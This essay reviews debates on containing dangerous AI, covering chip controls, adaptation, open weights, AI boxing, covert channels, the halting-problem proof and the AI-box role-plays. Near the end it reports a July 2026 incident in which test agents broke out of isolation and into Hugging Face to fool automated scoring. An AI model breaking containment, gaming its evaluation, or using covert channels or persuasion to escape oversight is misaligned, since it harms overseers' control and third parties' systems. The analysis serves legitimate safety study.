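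Nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return is, because researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many and can't predict before training what a model will be able to do. Barnett therefore recommends that governments act early to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in few places, develop better monitoring, require AI companies to report on capabilities, and start talks between the United States and China. Small buyers could rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips.

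This reasoning has a weakness. One could say at any date that the threshold might be close, so it can't settle how much a government should spend on caution. Barnett answers that his measures are relatively cheap, which is plausible for tracking chips and reporting capabilities. The research restrictions would cost much more, and he thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some of them.

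International verification would be hard too. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. He thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept the same for AI unless they come to fear a race to catastrophe. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, is more hopeful, arguing that all governments should in principle be able to agree to ban superintelligence, since no state gains from a technology that nobody can control (Browne, 2026). This argument is persuasive for a government that believes nobody can control superintelligence, but one that expects to control it, or fears that a rival might, has a reason to go ahead.

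### When control begins, how long it lasts and whom it watches

Barnett wants control to begin before a dangerous model exists. Hendrycks and colleagues would let powerful states build advanced systems but control who else gets them. Suleyman wants some control at every stage. Bostrom argues that people may not recognise a civilisation-destroying technology until someone has invented it, so the means of control must exist beforehand, even though they would mostly be used afterwards.

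How long control must last depends on whether defences ever become adequate. For Bostrom, a vulnerability closes once people can afford adequate protection against it, and some may never close. Suleyman expects the need for control to be permanent. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes a line from his book saying that the narrow path "must be walked forever from here on out". Barnett's limit on training would need constant revision, since better algorithms reduce the computation that a dangerous model requires. All three call for more than Helen Toner does, an AI policy researcher who would treat a delay mainly as time to prepare defences.

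The authors disagree most about how much containment should intrude on people's lives, but much of that difference comes from timing. While a danger still depends on large data centres, inspectors can monitor the chips and leave most people alone, although Barnett would also have officials regularly interview AI researchers about their work. Once a dangerous capability runs on equipment that millions of people own, governments would need something like Bostrom's freedom tags to find every user. Suleyman considers such a world a disaster in itself.

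## The view that society should adapt instead of restricting access

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner accepts most of the argument for containing dangerous AI. She agrees that AI could soon make it much easier to attack a power grid or engineer a pathogen, that some people will try, and that society could not reliably stop them today. But she rejects the usual conclusion that the only way to manage this danger is to keep capable models out of most people's hands indefinitely. She thinks this would fail and that governments would take away a great deal of freedom in the attempt.

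### Why a fixed capability gets harder to restrict

Toner starts with the cost of training AI. The best model costs more to train each year because developers keep using more computing power. But once one model has reached a certain level of ability, other developers can reach it at a lower cost each year, because chips improve and researchers find more efficient training methods. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. The computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, a capability that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight.

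A government can therefore try to restrict either the frontier or a fixed capability, meaning a set level of ability such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox. To restrict the frontier, it can watch the few organisations that can afford the largest computing clusters. To restrict a fixed capability, it has to watch everyone who can afford that capability, and their number keeps growing. Misuse is mostly a matter of fixed capabilities, because a terrorist only needs a model that is good enough for the attack, even if better ones exist.

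Toner illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose advances in nuclear technology kept reducing how much uranium a small bomb needed and how enriched it had to be. At first, inspectors could guard the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective each year.

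Toner imagines nuclear bombs getting easier to make over time, so that people can see the danger coming, whereas in Bostrom's thought experiment they become easy to make all at once. Real nuclear weapons have not followed Toner's path, but she thinks AI does. She estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

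Like Schneier's case against a ban, this argument is weaker if the decline is slow. Toner also doesn't claim that chip controls are useless for every purpose. Export controls can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but they may limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips a frontier model needs.

Advocates of open models think the argument for adaptation has already been confirmed, because some of Mythos's results were quickly reproduced. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, Anthropic's limits on access controlled one model but not the capability.

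### The adaptation buffer

Many supporters of open-source AI argue only that governments shouldn't restrict access, because restriction is oppressive and doesn't work. Toner objects that this does nothing to reduce the original danger.

Toner proposes treating the release lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, and developers could use the best models to improve widely used defensive software before attackers have equivalent models. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. Much of this work doesn't involve AI. Toner says she is not an expert in either field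 and offers these measures as a sketch.

The buffer for a capability starts when people can clearly forecast it and ends when it becomes widely available.、Earlier forecasts or delays in wide availability can therefore lengthen the buffer.

Limited restrictions give society more time to adapt. Toner favours developers keeping new frontier models private for a while, with open equivalents following months or years later.

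Better forecasts make the buffer open earlier. Some AI companies run "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a biological weapon. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had already opened for models that could help novices make known pathogens. Forecasting is attractive because it doesn't restrict anyone's access, but an early warning is only useful if someone acts on it.

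### Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan share Toner's doubts about enforcement and add a political objection. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. Thompson didn't define "extraordinary", so they offer three marks of it:

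- The measure is precautionary, restricting people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, especially when a milder alternative exists.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A limit on releasing models, for example, falls on a company because criminals might misuse its product.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

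A measure doesn't need all three marks to count as extraordinary, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release relatively mild and call export controls on chips modest. They are much more worried about licences for models and limits on open weights. They ask supporters of such measures to say where they would stop, and cite the failed American attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s as a warning.

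The first mark is the most debatable. It makes any attempt to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened harder to justify, and the first demonstrated harm from a technology like Bostrom's black ball could be the destruction of civilization. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept that precaution is sometimes right.

Kapoor and Narayanan's practical complaint is that nonproliferation depends on a single control point. Controls on enriched uranium were enormously costly, but they were partly enforceable because it is hard to make nuclear weapons without uranium. The two argue that AI has no equivalent, so one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the whole policy. The damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they propose three kinds of control, although only the control on chips would still work once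 a model's weights get out.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that if only a few companies are allowed to offer capable models, many applications will depend on the same ones, and a flaw in one model will expose every application that uses it. Worms spread this way in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

Resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, relies on defences spread across society. Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is the response to internet worms, which caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies paid people who reported flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, tested their products automatically and got better at patching them. Governments did not restrict access to computers or the internet.

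Their other example is automated bug-finding. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones make it crash. Symbolic execution works out which inputs would send a program down each possible path. Both methods have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download the tools. Defenders still gained more than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

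Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that these changes weren't painless. For a time, attackers had a clear advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They think government action might have reduced the harm.

The worms are reassuring only about harms that a society can survive and learn from. The bug-finding tools are a closer comparison, but a fuzzer usually leaves a skilled person to turn a crash into a working attack, and newer AI models increasingly do that part too. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports test scores for two successive versions of an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The newer version scored 84.5 on a test of finding flaws, up from 77.2, and 54.4 on a test of exploiting them, up from 24.4. Experience with fuzzers may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of tools that can both find and exploit flaws.

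### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues make the advice to adapt more precise by dividing the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Nonproliferation acts on the first two stages, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the last three.

Bernardi and colleagues use the example of a criminal who writes deceptive emails with AI to get into an arms manufacturer's computers. Avoidance means making the attack less likely to be attempted. The company can hide its employees' names and contact details, and the threat of punishment may deter the criminal. Defence means making the emails less likely to succeed, for example by training employees to spot them or by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. If the criminal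 gets in anyway and sells the company's weapon designs to a hostile state, the remaining option is remedy. The company might have planted false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust what it has bought.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that defences belong at these later stages, using persuasive emails as an example. A model asked to write one can't distinguish marketing from fraud. A filter on the recipient's computer has more information, because it can check for suspicious patterns and links. It also works against fraudulent emails that people write themselves.

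The framework helps people find options, but it doesn't show that enough of them exist. Each kind of measure works much better against some dangers than others. Backups and compensation can undo much of the damage from a cyberattack, for example, but nothing can bring back people who have died in an epidemic. Bernardi and colleagues warn that adaptation can be slow even when the facts are clear. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

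### The case for open weights

Advocates of open-weight models go further than Toner, because they see the spread of AI as mostly good. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case on behalf of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, which publishes such models itself.

Much of the case for this view concerns the benefits of wide access to AI. Hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can run open-weight models on their own computers without sending the data to another company. Developers can adapt these models to languages and professions that large companies neglect. Security teams can modify and use them without waiting for a supplier's permission.

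Open weights also allow closer scrutiny. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and some research on how models work internally requires access to the weights. Testers can attack the model with the same tools a real attacker would use.

The political argument for open weights is that they spread power beyond a few companies and countries. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) draws on events that June. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when it rerouted requests that looked like distillation. Researchers objected, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the rerouting visible. The next day, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both entirely because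 complying was so complicated. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to Lawfare. But other countries had seen that Washington could cut off their access at will.

This is a strong argument against letting one company or government decide who may use AI, but a weaker one for publishing any particular model, because publication also means a country cannot control who uses the model to attack it. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that even the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples.

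The cost of hardware also limits both the risks and the benefits of the largest open-weight models. Cornelißen puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Tse and colleagues infer that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But these models also do little for a villager with an old laptop, who may have to wait for smaller models to catch up.

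Tse and colleagues recommend that developers weigh the exposure a release creates against what society can absorb, rather than publish everything. The same model might be safe to release in two years but not now, or safe in a country with good defences but not in one without them, although a developer can't publish weights in only one country.

### When the defences are late or missing

Biology is the hardest case for adaptation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" (quoted in *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*), though he thinks new technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence. Nobody can patch a human body the way a company patches its software, and most of Toner's biological measures would take years.

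Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that governments can act on those other needs now. This is a good reason to start preparing, and stockpiles of masks would be useful whether the next epidemic was natural or deliberate. But the argument doesn't show that the measures would be ready in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that models already outperform PhD-level experts on some tests relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that users can consistently get around the safeguards. It adds societal resilience to its main research areas because prevention is so difficult.

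Speed is a problem even in cybersecurity, where defenders have the most experience. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that Mythos and other new models have made it much faster to discover flaws, but that organisations have not fixed them any faster. Until those flaws are fixed, better discovery may help attackers more than defenders. A reader's comment on *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* makes a more general argument that attackers and defenders stay roughly in balance when conditions change slowly relative to how fast each side adapts, but that after a large and sudden change, defenders may never get the chance to adapt.

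Toner concedes nearly all of this. She says a buffer could be too short, hospitals or power companies could prove too hard to reform, and a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. If several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, she wouldn't like society's chances. She claims only that using the available time well is a better bet than concentrating on access.

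It is also unclear who will do the work of adapting. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in resilience. They explain convincingly that resilience requires lawmakers to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and small businesses to change their habits. Restricting one company can take a single order from the president. The Stimson Center adds that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks.

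This weakens the case for relying on resilience. It isn't fair to compare the restrictions governments would really impose with a resilience programme they have so far declined to fund. But adaptation has the practical advantage that it can succeed piecemeal. As Toner points out, a city or a company can improve its own defences without waiting for an international agreement.

### An AI that acts against people

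All this assumes that the danger comes from people who misuse AI. Toner explicitly excludes from her argument the possibility that AI systems might take control. She says societies have often adapted to dangerous new tools but have no experience with machines more capable than people. She is much less confident that adaptation would help in that case.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research might settle it. They would rely largely on the same defences against it as against misuse, such as secure infrastructure. They also expect organisations to give a system important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones.

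An AI system's good record on low-stakes tasks is reassuring only if the system would behave the same way when the stakes are high. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes such a record less informative. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. They may be right, but a plan that depends on solving this problem first still requires keeping a dangerous system contained until someone solves it.

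Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to a slower loss of control, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems efficient. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes roles, require human oversight, and remove AI decision-makers that do harm. These are sensible protections against careless institutions, but they would be less effective against a system that could prevent its own removal.

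Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, should help whatever AI turns out to be like. Their most important concession is that another proposal, encouraging open releases, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend encouraging open releases cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Since nobody can recall published weights, a change of course would apply only to later models.

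Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as merely a new tool deeply wrong, but says their policies may still be correct. It argues that if AI is so unusual, it is even more important not to slow down one's own defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. This argument supports building defensive AI quickly, but it doesn't show that anyone could control that AI.

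### Where restriction and adaptation are the same policy

In practice, advocates of adaptation and advocates of nonproliferation often recommend the same policies. Toner says that when she presses people who favor nonproliferation, many want open releases delayed by a year or two, better protection against theft, and time for defenders to prepare. She wants much the same. She suspects that some of them fear an AI takeover but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. Listeners then take them to be arguing for permanent surveillance, which makes the debate needlessly bitter.

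The overlap is clearest in staged release, which means making a model available to progressively larger groups. Bernardi and colleagues first list it among the measures that control how AI spreads, and later recommend it as a way to give society time to adapt.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights until 28 August, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Vetted security partners tested the model before the weights were published. Two weeks is a short time to fix any problems the partners found, but even a company committed to open weights saw a reason to wait.

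Critics of restriction make similar allowances. Kapoor and Narayanan say that limiting access might help in the short run, and the Stimson Center accepts that temporary limits may have been right for Mythos. From the other side of the debate, *Beyond the Binary* argues that societies should prepare for misuse while threats are still fairly limited, but that this preparation must reinforce governance, not replace it. Screening DNA orders, which almost everyone here supports, is also a restriction, though on materials instead of models.

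They still disagree about what to do if the delay ends before the defences are ready. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep trying to deny terrorists the capability. Toner expects it to spread regardless and would put the effort into defences. Some officials seem to agree with her about cyberattacks. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued an urgent warning about AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can reserve AI's offensive abilities for people with good intentions.

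## The view that a highly capable AI cannot be kept in a box

Restriction and adaptation mostly address people who would misuse AI. Some researchers worry more about an AI system that works against the people running it. They think a system far more capable than those people could not be contained, and many conclude that nobody should train one. Barnett reaches the same conclusion about catastrophically dangerous models.

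The main argument for this view is that a box can be safe or useful but not both. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set it out in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI's owners could easily stop it from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but then it couldn't help to cure cancer. To get the effects they built it for, the owners have to let something out, and whatever they let out can also have effects they don't want.

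Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. Its owners hope it will give her technology no human could have invented. To build that technology, Alice has to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can act in the world through her. This argument would apply even if Alice were impossible to corrupt, although people often take it to be an argument that a clever AI would talk its guard into releasing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI probably could do that too.

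The argument is stronger for some kinds of output than for others. If the owners ask for a mathematical proof, a small trusted program can check every step, so it hardly matters what wrote the proof. Nobody can check a new machine that way, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to inspecting a device built by aliens who want to trick you. A lot of useful work falls between these two cases, so how much usefulness an AI loses by being boxed depends on how much of that work people can check without trusting it.

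### From leaking programs to oracles

Computer scientists faced a similar problem when they started using programs that other people had written. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could run such a program on confidential data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner.

The program could leave the data in a file for its owner to collect. It could also hide information in the bill for its services, since the owner has to see the bill. Or it could vary how much it calculates and how much it reads from disk, so that another program on the same machine could detect the pattern from changes in speed. Lampson called this a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information. Any effect on the machine, however small, is enough for the channel to work, although it may be very slow.

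Total isolation would stop the leaks, but Lampson called it "quite impractical", because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can carry a message. He proposed instead that the customer should determine everything the owner can observe. The customer can work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system can slow the program down so that its speed reveals nothing. If that slows the program too much, the customer can accept a small leak and limit its rate. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the covert channels seemed to slow the system down unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

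Lampson's solution works because the customer already knows what the bill should be. People consult an AI because they don't already know what the answer should be. So even if engineers closed every covert channel, the AI could still affect the world through its answers.

Limiting how fast information can leave the box also helps less with an AI, because its keepers act on what it tells them. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry only 20 bits, but that is enough to single out one of about a million plans. If the keepers carry out that plan, the AI has had a large effect while sending out very little information.

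Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the most obvious compromise, an "oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even this limited kind of AI would be hard to control. Unlike an AI that acts for itself, an oracle lets a person read each answer and decide whether to act on it, but this is a safeguard only if the person sometimes decides not to.

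### The AI-box role-plays

Some people told Yudkowsky that nothing an AI could type would ever persuade them to let it out. In 2002 he offered to test this in a private text chat, where he would play the AI and the other person would play the gatekeeper for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't released him by then, he would pay. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out.

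Yudkowsky then wrote rules for later games. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so tricking them doesn't count, and neither does persuading them to accept the blueprint for a dangerous machine. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can resist in any way, including by being illogical or dropping out of character. The players may reveal only the result unless both agree to share more. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because people who read a winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them.

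In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Eliezer Yudkowsky reports three more AI-box games against people who offered to pay thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

Three wins in five games refute the claim that no determined gatekeeper could be persuaded to release the AI, but they don't show how often it would happen. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players were not a random sample, and without transcripts nobody can tell whether the gatekeepers gave in for reasons that would apply to a real AI. The gatekeepers also knew that the AI was played by a man and that releasing him was harmless. Both of Yudkowsky's losses came when the gatekeepers had a lot of money at stake. This may mean that people resist better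 when they have more to lose, but two games are very weak evidence.

The rules also exclude most of what a careful developer would do. A single gatekeeper makes the decision and can't consult friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. If the gatekeeper wants to test the AI's cure for cancer, the AI player decides how the test turned out. These rules suit the narrow claim that Yudkowsky wanted to test, but they put the gatekeeper in a weaker position than necessary in practice. A gatekeeper's win isn't very reassuring either, because the human playing the AI is much less capable than a superintelligence would be.

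Other people have since played the game, with mixed results. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* reports two wins and proposes changes to Yudkowsky's rules. The most instructive game may be the one in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, which the AI player lost. The gatekeeper held out for two hours and 20 minutes by stalling like a bureaucrat, but gave the AI the medical databases of 500 hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and allowed a release of nanobots. This supports the argument about Alice better than any of Yudkowsky's wins, because the gatekeeper gave the AI enormous influence while, under the rules, keeping it in its box.

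### The halting problem

Other researchers have looked for a mathematical proof that containment is impossible. The best-known attempt builds on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936.

A program that counts down from ten to zero will stop, but one that keeps adding one to a number will run forever if it has unlimited memory. The halting problem is to find a single method that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

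Turing proved that no such method exists, and Alonzo Church reached the same conclusion independently. To see why, suppose that someone has written a program called Halt that always predicts correctly whether another program will stop. A programmer could then use Halt to write a program called Contrary, which works as follows:

1. Contrary receives the text of some program.
2. It uses Halt to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
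3. If the prediction is "it stops", Contrary runs for ever. If the prediction is "it runs for ever", Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it runs for ever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run for ever. Halt is wrong either way, so no program can do what Halt was supposed to do.

### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this result to dangerous AI. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in 2021.

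Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether anyone could write a function, Harm(R, D), that decides for every program R and input D whether running R on D will harm people. A second function, Control, would use the result to block harmful programs and let all others run. They call a superintelligence "containable" if such a control strategy exists for it.

To show that Harm is impossible, they construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T, together with an input I, and does two things in order:

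1. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, so that this step can't hurt anyone.
2. If T finishes, it runs HarmHumans, a program that does harm people.

HaltHarm therefore harms people if T eventually stops, and harms nobody if T runs for ever. In symbols:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T halts on I.

Anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program halts, they would put the program into HaltHarm and use Harm to check whether the result was harmful. Since nobody can solve the halting problem, Harm can't exist, and neither can Control, which depends on it.

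Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program that a computer can run, and that it could harm people. They add that Rice's theorem, a broader result of the same kind, makes it impossible to decide in general whether a program is superintelligent. They infer that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived.

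### What the proof leaves open

The proof is valid, but it doesn't justify the paper's title. It shows that no method can give the right answer for every possible program. A developer wants to know whether one particular program is safe, and that might still be provable. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that the same is true of the halting problem, where any method will fail on infinitely many programs but can still give correct answers about others.

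The "busy beaver", an example from Alfonseca and colleagues, illustrates this. It is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers, and the paper mentions about 40 programs, with only five internal states each, that nobody had yet proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state case with a computer-checked proof, confirming that the champion found in 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver. The general problem is still undecidable, and even these tiny programs took decades to settle, which is not very encouraging for anyone who hopes to verify a superintelligence.

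A safe control strategy also doesn't have to be right about every program. Control has to let every harmless program run, but a cautious developer could drop that requirement, give the checkers a month to prove that a program is safe, and refuse to run it if they failed. This rule always produces a decision, and if the proofs are sound, it never lets a harmful program run. The developer could refuse to run HaltHarm without knowing whether it would ever cause harm.

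Lampson had already accepted this trade-off in 1973. He wanted to confine any program, but he didn't expect every program that worked unconfined to work under confinement. He also noted that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program while it runs, not a property of the program itself. Someone who cuts the network cable doesn't have to predict how the program would have used it.

A developer this cautious must refuse every harmless program that nobody can prove harmless, probably including many of the most useful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, works only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs, such as train scheduling. They think it would be unusable for an AI meant to help with epidemics or poverty, because such an AI would need information about the whole world.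 This is a reasonable practical argument, but it doesn't follow from the halting problem, and better verification methods would weaken it.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that someone can define harm precisely, but I suspect that this is the harder problem. To prove that an oracle's answer was harmless, its keepers would need such a definition and a model of what people would do after reading the answer. If the oracle had told Alice how to build something she didn't understand, the keepers would be no better able than she was to tell whether it was harmless.

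Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to ordinary software too. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to nuclear war, yet people open apps every day, confident that it won't. They doubt that such "practical safety" would extend to superintelligence. They may well be right, but the reason would be a superintelligence's capability rather than the theorem, which applies equally to the phone app.

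### The July 2026 breakout

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents took part, according to an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July and has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring.

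Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes several behaviors that people tend to conflate. An AI system breaks out when it gets past the limits of its own environment, and breaks in when it gets into someone else's. Both have now happened. He considers full escape still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

A model can break out while it is still running on its developer's computers, where the developer can turn it off. To escape for good, it would have to keep running somewhere the developer couldn't reach, for example by copying itself to other machines. The July incident doesn't meet the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control, although Booth writes that observers called it the first real case.

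Still, a leading AI company failed to contain these models, which were far less capable than the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. A system can therefore break out to get a better score, without any wish to be free. People who think of a boxed AI as a prisoner who wants to escape may overlook this.

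The incident is weaker evidence that no box could have held these models. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if it is correct, the company had better protection available and didn't use it, which is a reason to worry about relying on companies to box their own models, even if a good enough box is possible.

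### Whether a leaky box is worth having

Supporters of boxing can reply that imperfect isolation is still useful. It limits what a system can reach, so a breakout does less damage, and the attempt may give the system away. Lampson thought a program's attempt to get out might well get it caught. Some designs build on this idea. Bostrom's proposals for controlling a superintelligence, listed by Alfonseca and colleagues, include tripwires that automatically shut the system down if it becomes too dangerous. A developer can also give a system only the access its task requires, without first working out what the system is trying to do.

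Some simple arithmetic shows both the strength and the weakness of this reply. Suppose that each attempt to break out has a 1 per cent chance of success, and that 700 agents each try once, independently. The chance that all of them fail is less than one in a thousand. But if each attempt also has a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance that nobody notices anything is equally small. Everything then depends on whether a warning comes before the first success, and on whether anyone acts on it. (Real attempts are not independent, and agents that learn from one another's failures would do better than this.)

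OpenAI saw models leaving their test environment in late May but let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). After the July attack, Forlini reports, the company took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI has admitted that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The isolation therefore helped reveal the problem, as supporters of boxing would expect, but the people in charge didn't stop the test. The company now recommends that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack work independently of one another.

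An imperfect box becomes less useful as the AI inside it becomes more capable. If a system like today's makes many clumsy attempts to escape, its keepers get many chances to notice. A superintelligence, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear most, might make a single attempt that nobody notices, and its keepers might not be able to undo the result.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that hardly anyone is trying to keep AI in a box. They recall sceptics assuring them fifteen years ago that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Now companies connect their models to the internet, let them write and run programs, and offer them access to people's emails, photos and calendars, because a model that can do more makes more money. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a more reckless competitor would overtake any company that kept its AI tightly confined.

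This claim is about what companies will choose to do, which regulation could change. It also applies less to testing than to products. Customers pay for an assistant that can use the internet, but a company can test whether an unreleased model can break into computers without giving it internet access. OpenAI says it is making sure its models stay isolated during such tests. That protection mostly ends when the company releases the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack, is already a public product.

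## Whether past technologies were held back

Governments have tried for centuries to stop technologies from spreading, though nobody has ever had to contain a superintelligence. Suleyman and Bhaskar think these attempts have almost always failed. In their account, a useful technology attracts demand, competition makes it cheaper and better, and the lower price attracts more demand. They count nuclear weapons as the only partial exception, which they attribute to cost, complexity and the fear of mutual destruction.

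Some of the failed attempts at containment they cite are poor evidence. They write that Queen Elizabeth I tried to stop new knitting machines that threatened the guilds. By the usual account, she refused the inventor William Lee a patent, which denied him a monopoly but didn't forbid anyone to use the machine.

They also write that the Ottoman Empire tried to ban the printing press, and that Istanbul got its first officially approved press three hundred years later. If true, this would be a remarkable success for containment, since few people who want to restrict AI hope for anything close to that long.

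But the ban probably never happened. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), by the historian Kathryn Schwartz, traces the story to early modern European scholars who wanted to explain why the Ottomans did not print. Ottomans adopted the story in the nineteenth century, and historians made it standard in the twentieth. The surviving sources don't support it, according to an abstract by Schwartz that the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in 2023.

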